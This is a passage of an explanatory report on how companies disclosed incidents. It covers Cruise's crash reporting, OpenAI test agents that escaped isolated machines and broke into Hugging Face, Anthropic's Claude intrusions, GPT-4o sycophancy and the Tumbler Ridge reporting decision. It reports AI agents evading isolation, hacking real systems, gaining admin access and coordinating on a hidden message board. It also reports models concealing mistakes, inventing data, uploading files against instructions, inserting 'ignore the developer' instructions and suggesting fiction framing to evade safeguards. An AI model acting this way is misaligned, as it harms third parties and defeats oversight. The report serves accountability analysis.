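That gives about a 6% chance of another pedestrian injury in the ten days. The rate is based on a single crash, so it is unreliable. The risk from this defect was probably lower, because most such injuries would not involve dragging.

At 12:40 on 3 October, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that one crash didn't justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case". The argument is defensible, but Cruise stood to lose a great deal by stopping. The DMV's role was to make the same decision without that interest, and once it had the facts, it reached the opposite conclusion.

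### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA required the reports that Cruise got wrong under an order it first issued in June 2021, years before any law set reporting deadlines for general AI models. The order covers both fully automated driving and systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. In 2023, companies had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten days. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes, dropped both deadlines.

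| What happened | Present deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an air bag deployed; for automated cars, also a vehicle towed away | Five calendar days after notice |
| Less serious crashes of automated cars: damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the car crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the following month |
| Important new information about a crash already reported under the five-day rule | 15th of the month after the company receives it |

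The five days start when the company has "notice", which includes a news story or a customer's complaint, whether or not the company has verified it. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The longer deadline of five days would have made little difference to Cruise's failure, because its first report was on time. It might even have given someone who had seen the video time to read the draft. The rule on updates is a bigger concession. If a company files its report and then discovers in early October that its car dragged someone, it has until 15 November to tell NHTSA.

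In its May notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA said it would leave the order unchanged for now and planned to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected calls for independent checks on each report because they would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. It also declined to require reports of near misses or the total miles each fleet drives. The order names 106 companies, and the 2025 list includes General Motors but not Cruise. NHTSA expects about 6,500 five-day reports a year.

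NHTSA publishes the data on its website and updates it monthly, after removing personal details and anything a company has claimed as confidential business information. Companies can claim only three items as confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The narrative would contain details such as a car stopping and then moving again with someone underneath.

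## OpenAI and the intrusion into Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet from machines that were supposed to be cut off from it. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to try to cheat on the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this.

Cruise's leaders knew the important facts about their crash by the next morning. At OpenAI, several groups of employees had each seen part of the problem before the intrusion, but the security managers did not know all of it. Four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI found out that its own models were responsible.

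Most public information about who knew what comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. A separate review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. The evaluation group METR wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records that the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public evidence of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

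### What staff saw before the intrusion

OpenAI was running the models as agents, meaning each one worked through a long task on its own by running programs on a computer. In the hacking tests, it switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It relied on isolated machines to keep the models away from the outside world.

By 26 May some agents in training had found a way onto the internet. They had also begun leaving notes for one another on an internal software-package server, which OpenAI later described as a message board. An internal team noticed both at about that time. The managers who needed this information in July did not receive it, and OpenAI has not explained why.

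On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using the message board and the server to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They had found the right cause but failed to recognise what the information meant. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but attacks by agents during a hacking test may have looked like a sign that the test was working.

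The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' logins and rebuilt it, which also happened to wipe the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Information had therefore not reached the security managers from either the team that saw the agents in May or the people who answered the managers' alerts.

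OpenAI did quickly report the software flaw that the agents had used. On 6 July, a day after finding the server compromised, it told JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for agents that had got out of a test.

### From the first signs to the disclosure

The table counts each date from 11 July, when agents first extracted secret data from Hugging Face's servers.

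| Date in 2026 | What happened | Distance from the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents on the internet and the message board | 46 days before |
| 27 June | An alert; staff let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 4 July | The server fails | 7 days before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 4 days before |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers begins | – |
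| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it with its own models and tells Hugging Face | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 days after |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and METR's review | 46 days after |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion 56 days after the first sighting. For 55 of those days, the people in charge did not know that they had a break-in at another company to disclose. OpenAI spent only the last day deciding what to tell the public, so a legal deadline that ran from discovery would have covered only that day.

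The intrusion itself left very little time for a warning, whereas the signs in May and June had allowed weeks. On the morning of Friday 10 July, an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face logins that it had found exposed online. Nineteen hours later, agents were extracting secrets from the company's servers. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to notice the logins, understand them and reach the right person at Hugging Face before Saturday morning. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the message board over the following days and about 700 joined the attack.

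### Could OpenAI have stopped it?

Looking back in its technical report, OpenAI concluded that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than the company did, since an earlier response might still have failed to stop the breach. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which is a fair reading of the dates.

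Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have prevented the escape by itself. After the server failed, OpenAI stopped its hacking tests for about two days and fixed the faults it knew about, but the agents then got out through a flaw nobody had known of. If staff had halted the June test, repaired the same faults and started again a week later, much the same thing could have happened.

The sighting in May might have made more difference if it had reached the managers who handled the July outage. They were dealing with what looked like a compromised server. If they had known that agents had been reaching the internet and sharing methods for six weeks, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests off until the machines had no route to the internet. OpenAI took roughly this step after 20 July, when it blocked the test, denied the machines outside network access and removed the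 package server from that environment.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses, which examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitoring would be expected to catch it. Staff also have to act on an alert for it to be useful. Those who received one on 27 June read it correctly but let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

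Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts think ordinary precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Experts told WIRED that the weaknesses the agents used were common, and one researcher blamed the failure of decades-old security practices more than AI. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, telling Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than the company expected but that its controls had also been insufficient.

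The events of early July support the experts on isolation more than on repairs. OpenAI had closed the known holes by 7 July, and the agents found another within about a day. Isolating a machine from the internet does not require finding every hole. If the experts are right, OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion without telling anyone outside the company. Its silence may have affected what outsiders did before and after the break-in, but it did not cause the break-in.

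### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and published its notice on the 16th. By then it had removed the intruder, fixed the flaws, begun replacing its passwords and keys, brought in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used. It thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into helping or used a freely downloadable one.

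The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data.

The notice described an intruder that seemed to be built on security research software and worked through many short-lived, isolated machines. OpenAI had been running something very similar, and its staff had dealt with agents attacking an internal server less than two weeks before, but nobody seems to have connected this with the notice. Hugging Face came across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, although it is not clear when.

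On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents in another run of the test. Early on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Each company had part of the evidence, and within a day of sharing it they worked out what had happened.

The three days between OpenAI's first contact and that answer did little harm to Hugging Face, which had already contained the intrusion, but more to OpenAI, whose agents were still working inside its own network. On 19 July the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. According to Sabin, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. If someone had recognised the agents in Hugging Face's notice on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days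 earlier.

OpenAI told the public about the intrusion on 21 July, much faster than Cruise, which took three weeks to describe the dragging publicly. OpenAI also volunteered embarrassing facts, but its first account was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July, but did not mention that employees had seen agents on the internet in May or that staff had let a test continue in June. Those facts appeared in the technical report 36 days later.

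The July statement also needed correcting. It called the more capable of the two models involved "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. At first the company treated the episode mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later came to see it as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways their developer did not intend. These corrections matter to anyone judging the company, but other developers could already act on the first version, as Anthropic did two days later.

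### What came out in August and September

The technical report described activity on Hugging Face's site from well before July. On 13 May, 59 days before the intrusion, an agent that was allowed to use the internet was looking for a missing file and logged in with a Hugging Face user's access token (a kind of password) that someone had left exposed online. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository (an online folder for files) on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion.

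Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) gave a more serious account on 17 September, reporting that agents had taken over user accounts and probed Hugging Face itself for vulnerabilities as early as May. Such probing is much closer to what happened in July than searching the site for a file. Even if the May and July episodes were technically unrelated, the first was a warning about where agents might go when stuck on a task.

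On 4 September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been almost unused for a decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. That wording suggests that the company already knew about it. If so, this comes closer to withholding than anything in the Hugging Face case, although the company may have had no rule for deciding whether to disclose it. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

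On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure process, with targets of six or twelve business days for most cases, and used it to report six further incidents. Fried and Sabin describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including one to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
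- A model searched public code for exposed keys, and made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing services, once in October 2025 and once in January 2026, without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training tasks exchanged requests and answers on the package server.
- Agents that were working together uploaded a workbook to public services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

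The earliest of these incidents happened about eleven months before the public heard of it. Urgent warnings about most of them would not have helped outsiders much. A model that invents data in training, for example, harms nobody until somebody relies on the result. The uploads are different because a file on a public service stays exposed until someone removes it. If any of those files contained private material, its owner needed to know within days. OpenAI has not reported that the uploads harmed anyone.

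By January 2026, models had twice put files on the public internet without permission. In May, agents used strangers' logins. Someone who saw the whole list of incidents in June would have been less likely to treat the alert on the 27th as a quirk of one test.

### Three intrusions by Claude models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

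In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were connected, however, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. The models mostly took the real organisations for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

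| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | The earliest in April |
| When the developer found out | 20 July, 9 days after the start | 24 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest |
| When it told those affected | The same day | 27 July, three days later; it had not yet reached one of the three by 30 July |
| When it told the public | 21 July, one day after finding out | 30 July, six days after finding out |
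| Whether those affected had noticed | Yes, before OpenAI did | No, in the two cases where Anthropic had made contact |

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's broke out of a restricted environment. This distinction would have been little comfort to the three organisations affected, but it is a reasonable account of the models' behaviour. The argument is weaker for the model that continued to act against a company it had identified as real.

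Hugging Face caught its intruder within days and changed its passwords. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so for up to three or four months they had no reason to fix the weak points or replace credentials that a test had exposed. Anthropic had records of the intrusions throughout, but nobody had read them closely enough to notice. The company acknowledges that it and Irregular could both have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

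### Who was deciding without the information

Other AI developers are the clearest case of outsiders whose decisions depended on what OpenAI knew. Anthropic found its own incidents three days after reading OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had privately warned other developers on 26 May and Anthropic had reacted as quickly, it would have found the April intrusion by 29 May, eight weeks earlier than it did. The affected company could then have secured its systems in early June.

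Eight weeks is probably an upper limit. A note that some agents had got onto the internet would have been much less alarming than the news that they had broken into a well-known company, and Anthropic might not have acted on it. It would also have come too late to prevent anything that happened in April. Anthropic does not date its later incidents, so it is unclear whether a warning in May could have prevented any of them. Sabin notes that Meta also reported, in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Companies running the same kind of test evidently had similar problems and could fix them quickly once they knew to look.

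A warning would have been most useful to Hugging Face's responders before 11 July. If OpenAI had told them in May that its agents were logging in with exposed tokens, they could have searched for other exposed tokens and cancelled them. The 14 logins that agents used in July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Cancelling them would have removed the agents' way in, at least for a time. But the agents might have found other logins, and they also relied on flaws in Hugging Face's systems that the company did not know about.

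After the intrusion, OpenAI's information would have saved the responders some work but probably would not have changed the outcome. They had trouble analysing the attack because commercial AI models rejected requests containing the intruder's commands, misclassifying them as an attack. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme for security professionals once the two companies were working together. By then, Hugging Face had run the analysis on a model it operated itself, finishing in hours what it says usually takes days. Neither company's account indicates that knowing the source sooner would have contained the intrusion faster.

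The people whose logins the agents used could simply cancel them. On 16 July, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens, which was the right advice whoever the intruder was. The owners of the tokens used in May could have acted seven weeks earlier if someone had told them. Agents also used four accounts on four other services during the July intrusion, and a few more in other tests. On 28 July, eight days after making the connection, OpenAI was still notifying those services. It had seen no evidence of wider damage to them, so the delay may have done no harm.

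OpenAI's own customers had less at stake. The company says the incident did not affect their data. A business deciding how much freedom to give an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, might have wanted to know how the model behaved in tests. But OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A cautious customer might have restricted the agent's access anyway. There is no evidence that the delay in reporting changed any customer's decision.

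Security advisers were writing guidance before they knew where the attack had come from. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026) appeared on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first of its kind and gave no hint that it had begun as a test. This made little difference to companies worried about break-ins, which need much the same defences against a criminal's agent as against an escaped one. But companies that run such agents themselves also needed advice to check their own test machines, and that advice was missing.

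Legislators were in a similar position. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Constantin raises the same doubt about Europe's rules. Lawmakers might have written broader laws if they had known that models could do serious damage during testing, before release. But no one has identified a vote or an amendment that the missing information would have changed, and lawmakers can still change the laws now that they have it.

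State officials did react once the facts were public. The week the technical report came out, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's review establishes whom the team that saw the agents in May told about them, but those documents may eventually show it.

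## ChatGPT users in crisis and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The intrusion into Hugging Face took days, but a personal crisis or a plan for violence can develop over months in a user's conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI stores these conversations, so it may see warning signs that a user's parents, doctor or local police cannot. In April 2025 it released a model that encouraged people's bad ideas, because none of its tests measured whether a model did this. In June it banned a user whose chats had alarmed its staff, but decided not to tell the police. That user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February.

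### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

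OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early view of the cause. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them, and the training adjusts the model towards responses that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often reward agreement. OpenAI thinks the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

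The new version did well in automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the version despite the testers' unease because the other results were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

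OpenAI's trial with users compared a group on the new version with a group on the old, using measures such as ratings and usage. A flattering chatbot can do well on both, and other measures might have exposed the problem. OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and a forum post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial by the company and the MIT Media Lab on chatbots' psychological effects. But that research was not yet part of the release tests.

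OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a user whose chatbot suddenly began praising a reckless plan had no reason to think the model had changed. The company gave its first explanation on 29 April, when it had almost finished restoring the old version. A notice inside ChatGPT on the Sunday could have told users to be wary of recent advice while some were still deciding whether to follow it.

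### More than a million people a week

The April version was gone within a week, but people in distress kept using ChatGPT. That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many weekly users showed signs of a crisis. The numbers in the last column are based on the total of more than 800 million weekly users given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

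| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap and cannot be added together. OpenAI also warned that these conversations are so rare that a small change in how it detects them could change the figures a lot.

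OpenAI's figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people have suicidal thoughts without having used a chatbot, and some of them may then turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at any hour. To show cause, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, or follow people from before they started using it. OpenAI's figures come from neither kind of study. But a bad reply to a suicidal person can do harm whatever caused the distress, so how ChatGPT responded matters more than how many people were in crisis.

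OpenAI's test results are more worrying on that point. The company tested two versions of its newer model, GPT-5, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category and counted how often the responses met OpenAI's own standard.

| Type of conversation | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

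OpenAI had picked these conversations because its models handled them badly, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle an average chat. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the tests for mental health and emotional reliance as new, so the company had no standard test for those two categories when it released the earlier version in August.

OpenAI has responded to critics by saying that its model has become much safer. It worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimates that bad responses in real use fell by 65% to 80%. When the clinicians compared the model with GPT-4o, they found a smaller drop in undesirable responses, of 39% to 52%, and they agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

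For real use, OpenAI published the estimated fall in bad replies but not the starting rate, a gap like that in a SPEEDI map without a source term. A 65% fall would leave 3.5 bad replies in every 100 to suicidal users if the starting rate had been 10 in 100, but 0.35 if it had been 1 in 100. A parent or a regulator could therefore tell that ChatGPT had improved but not how dangerous it still was.

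### What parents, schools and doctors could have done

OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, which was probably the most useful fact for families. It added that its filters had let some content through because they rated the content as less serious than it was. A worried parent who typed in one alarming question would have seen a sympathetic reply and perhaps a helpline number, even though the safeguards might have broken down for a teenager who had been talking to ChatGPT every night for months.

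Parents who knew this could have limited long sessions or asked to look at the chats. Doctors could have asked patients about chatbots, as they do about sleep and alcohol. If teenagers resemble other users, a school with 1,000 pupils using ChatGPT every week might expect one or two to show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. But OpenAI's October figures had no breakdown by age or country, which made them hard for schools and national regulators to use.

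These people could have acted without OpenAI's figures, but they needed a reason to count chatbots among their concerns. OpenAI was in a better position than anyone else to know whether there was one.

A warning about their own child is much more useful to parents than a statistic about millions of users. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described OpenAI's plans in September to protect teenagers better and send some conversations with distressed users to a more careful model. That autumn, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress.

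OpenAI then released a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users to this version if it estimates they are under 18. Within two months, the advocacy group Common Sense Media had tested the teen version, found failures in five main areas and called it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

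### The lawsuits over users' deaths and threats

By then OpenAI faced "a string of lawsuits" over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). In the best-known case, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blamed ChatGPT. Saved conversations are better evidence about one death than a weekly percentage because they record what the chatbot wrote and when, though they can't show what the person would have done without it. The lawsuits may also establish when OpenAI's staff first noticed that the safeguards weakened in long chats, and so whether the company withheld the warning or discovered the problem late.

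In an April 2026 case, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept the man's account suspended and gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand his chat logs to her lawyers. She had to go to court to find out what he had been typing about her. OpenAI said that it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer said that the company had refused to act for months.

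### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

The facts of the Tumbler Ridge case are clearer because OpenAI has admitted most of them. In June 2025 its automated system flagged an account over possible violence and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but their leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

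| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account |
| 10 February 2026 | The user, now 18, kills eight people, six of them children, injures 27 and dies by suicide |
| By 21 February | OpenAI confirms the ban after a newspaper reports it |
| 24 February | Canadian ministers question OpenAI in Ottawa |
| 26 February | OpenAI promises changes in a letter to the government |
| April | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises to the town |
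| By July | Victims' families have sued OpenAI in California |
| 21 September | British Columbia and the local school board sue |

After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the investigating force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that the RCMP confirmed this. The public found out from the press, and BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* says that OpenAI was confirming a Wall Street Journal story.

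This is a clear case of withholding. The people at OpenAI who read the chats understood the possible danger, discussed whether to report them, and decided against it because OpenAI judged that the account did not meet its test for going to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) gives that test as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

That decision may have been correct if "imminent" is read literally, since the attack was more than seven months away and so probably not imminent in June. But the test was flawed because it excluded people who are thinking seriously about violence but have not picked a date, and these are the people whom police, relatives or a psychiatrist have the most time to reach. Japan's dose thresholds were inadequate for Iitate for a similar reason, as they too suited only a short emergency.

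The ban did little good by itself. It let the user know that OpenAI had noticed but didn't alert anyone who could step in, and the user got around it with a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for catching banned users who return.

No one can know whether a police report would have prevented the shooting. Officers would have had more than seven months to visit the home, ask about guns and speak to the school, but they might have found nothing they could act on. The families and the province have a strong case that OpenAI passed up a chance to prevent the shooting, but their case that a report would have prevented it is much weaker.

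### What OpenAI changed and what Canada has asked for

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the changes in the 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider calling the police. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. O'Leary wrote that, under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

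That last claim is hard to test, since everyone applying the new rules to this account already knows what happened. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI still promises to notify police only of an "imminent and credible risk", so the wording has also changed less than it might seem. The looser criteria help when a user is vague about a plan, but they may not help when the user won't have a plan for months.

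O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would put that work before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. OpenAI has said that it would have reported the shooter's account under those criteria. In March, Solomon asked for roughly this kind of review. He wanted the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

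OpenAI made its commitments voluntarily, but according to The Logic, federal ministers had threatened to impose changes through two planned bills on privacy and online harms if the company did not act quickly. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, objected that restricting access to chatbots would not settle the main issue of what a company must do once it has detected alarming behaviour.

In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial commissioners found that OpenAI had broken privacy law, but their investigation had begun in 2023 and concerned how the company collected and used personal data. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that the federal commissioner called the duty to disclose risks "a separate issue". Canadian officials have criticised OpenAI both for being careless with people's information and for failing to give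 some of it to the police. These criticisms are compatible, but a company trying to satisfy both needs a clear rule for when to report users' information to the police.

A court may end up establishing a duty to warn for AI companies. AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) reported in July that families had already sued in California. British Columbia filed its own suit there on 21 September against OpenAI and Altman. According to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the suit depends on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company, and all its claims were untested at filing. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) adds that the province accuses OpenAI of failing to deliver the reforms it promised.

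That same week the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were details of the attacker's chats. It reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had suggested presenting violent questions as fiction to get past its safeguards (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). The magazine did not describe its sources. The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

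If the article is accurate, OpenAI had evidence about its own product as well as about a user. The fictional framing might also explain some of the disagreement among OpenAI's reviewers, since a novelist's account could look similar.

### The privacy objection

Geist, writing soon after the shooting, accepts that a report to the police would have been better than a ban alone. He still opposes requiring companies to report users on weaker signs. He argues that people would face police investigations over things they typed in private, that companies would watch their users more closely, and that the same duty could spread to email, text messages and stored documents. He would rather require companies to publish their standards and how many reports they make to the police each year.

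The arithmetic of rare events supports him. OpenAI makes the same point about its detection of users in crisis: when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. People planning a massacre are much rarer than one in 10,000.

Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or one in ten million, are planning a serious attack. An automatic filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 other users. It would then flag:

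80 × 90% = 72 attackers

800,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 80,000 other people

OpenAI could report all of them to the police or have staff read their chats first. Suppose careful reviewers would report 80% of the attackers and clear 99% of the others. With a stricter threshold, closer to OpenAI's old one, they would report only half the attackers but clear 99.9% of the others.

| Who gets reported | Attackers | Other people | Share of reports that are right |
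|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the filter flags | 72 | 80,000 | 0.09% |
| Anyone who seriously worries a reviewer | 58 | 800 | 7% |
| Only those who seem an imminent danger | 36 | 80 | 31% |

All of these inputs are invented, and the real error rates could be far worse. In this example, sending every flag to the police would mean about 1,100 mistaken reports for each attacker, which is why nobody sensible proposes it. The choice between the other two rows is much closer. The looser threshold reports 22 more attackers than the strict one and 720 more harmless people, or about 33 for each extra attacker.

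The Tumbler Ridge account was well past the first row. It had gone through an automatic filter, and some of the dozen people who then read it were worried. Privacy is a good reason not to report weak signs, but it is a less convincing reason when OpenAI's reviewers had already disagreed about the account.

Whether 33 mistaken reports are acceptable depends mostly on what the police do next. Most people would probably accept short, unpleasant visits from officers trained in mental health to stop a school shooting, but an arrest is more serious. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. They accused him of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic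 tag and an order to stay away from the boy.

His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because someone reading one side of the conversation cannot tell whether he or the chatbot brought up violence, or whether it was all fiction. It is still unclear whether a child's life was saved or an innocent man was locked up for nearly two months.

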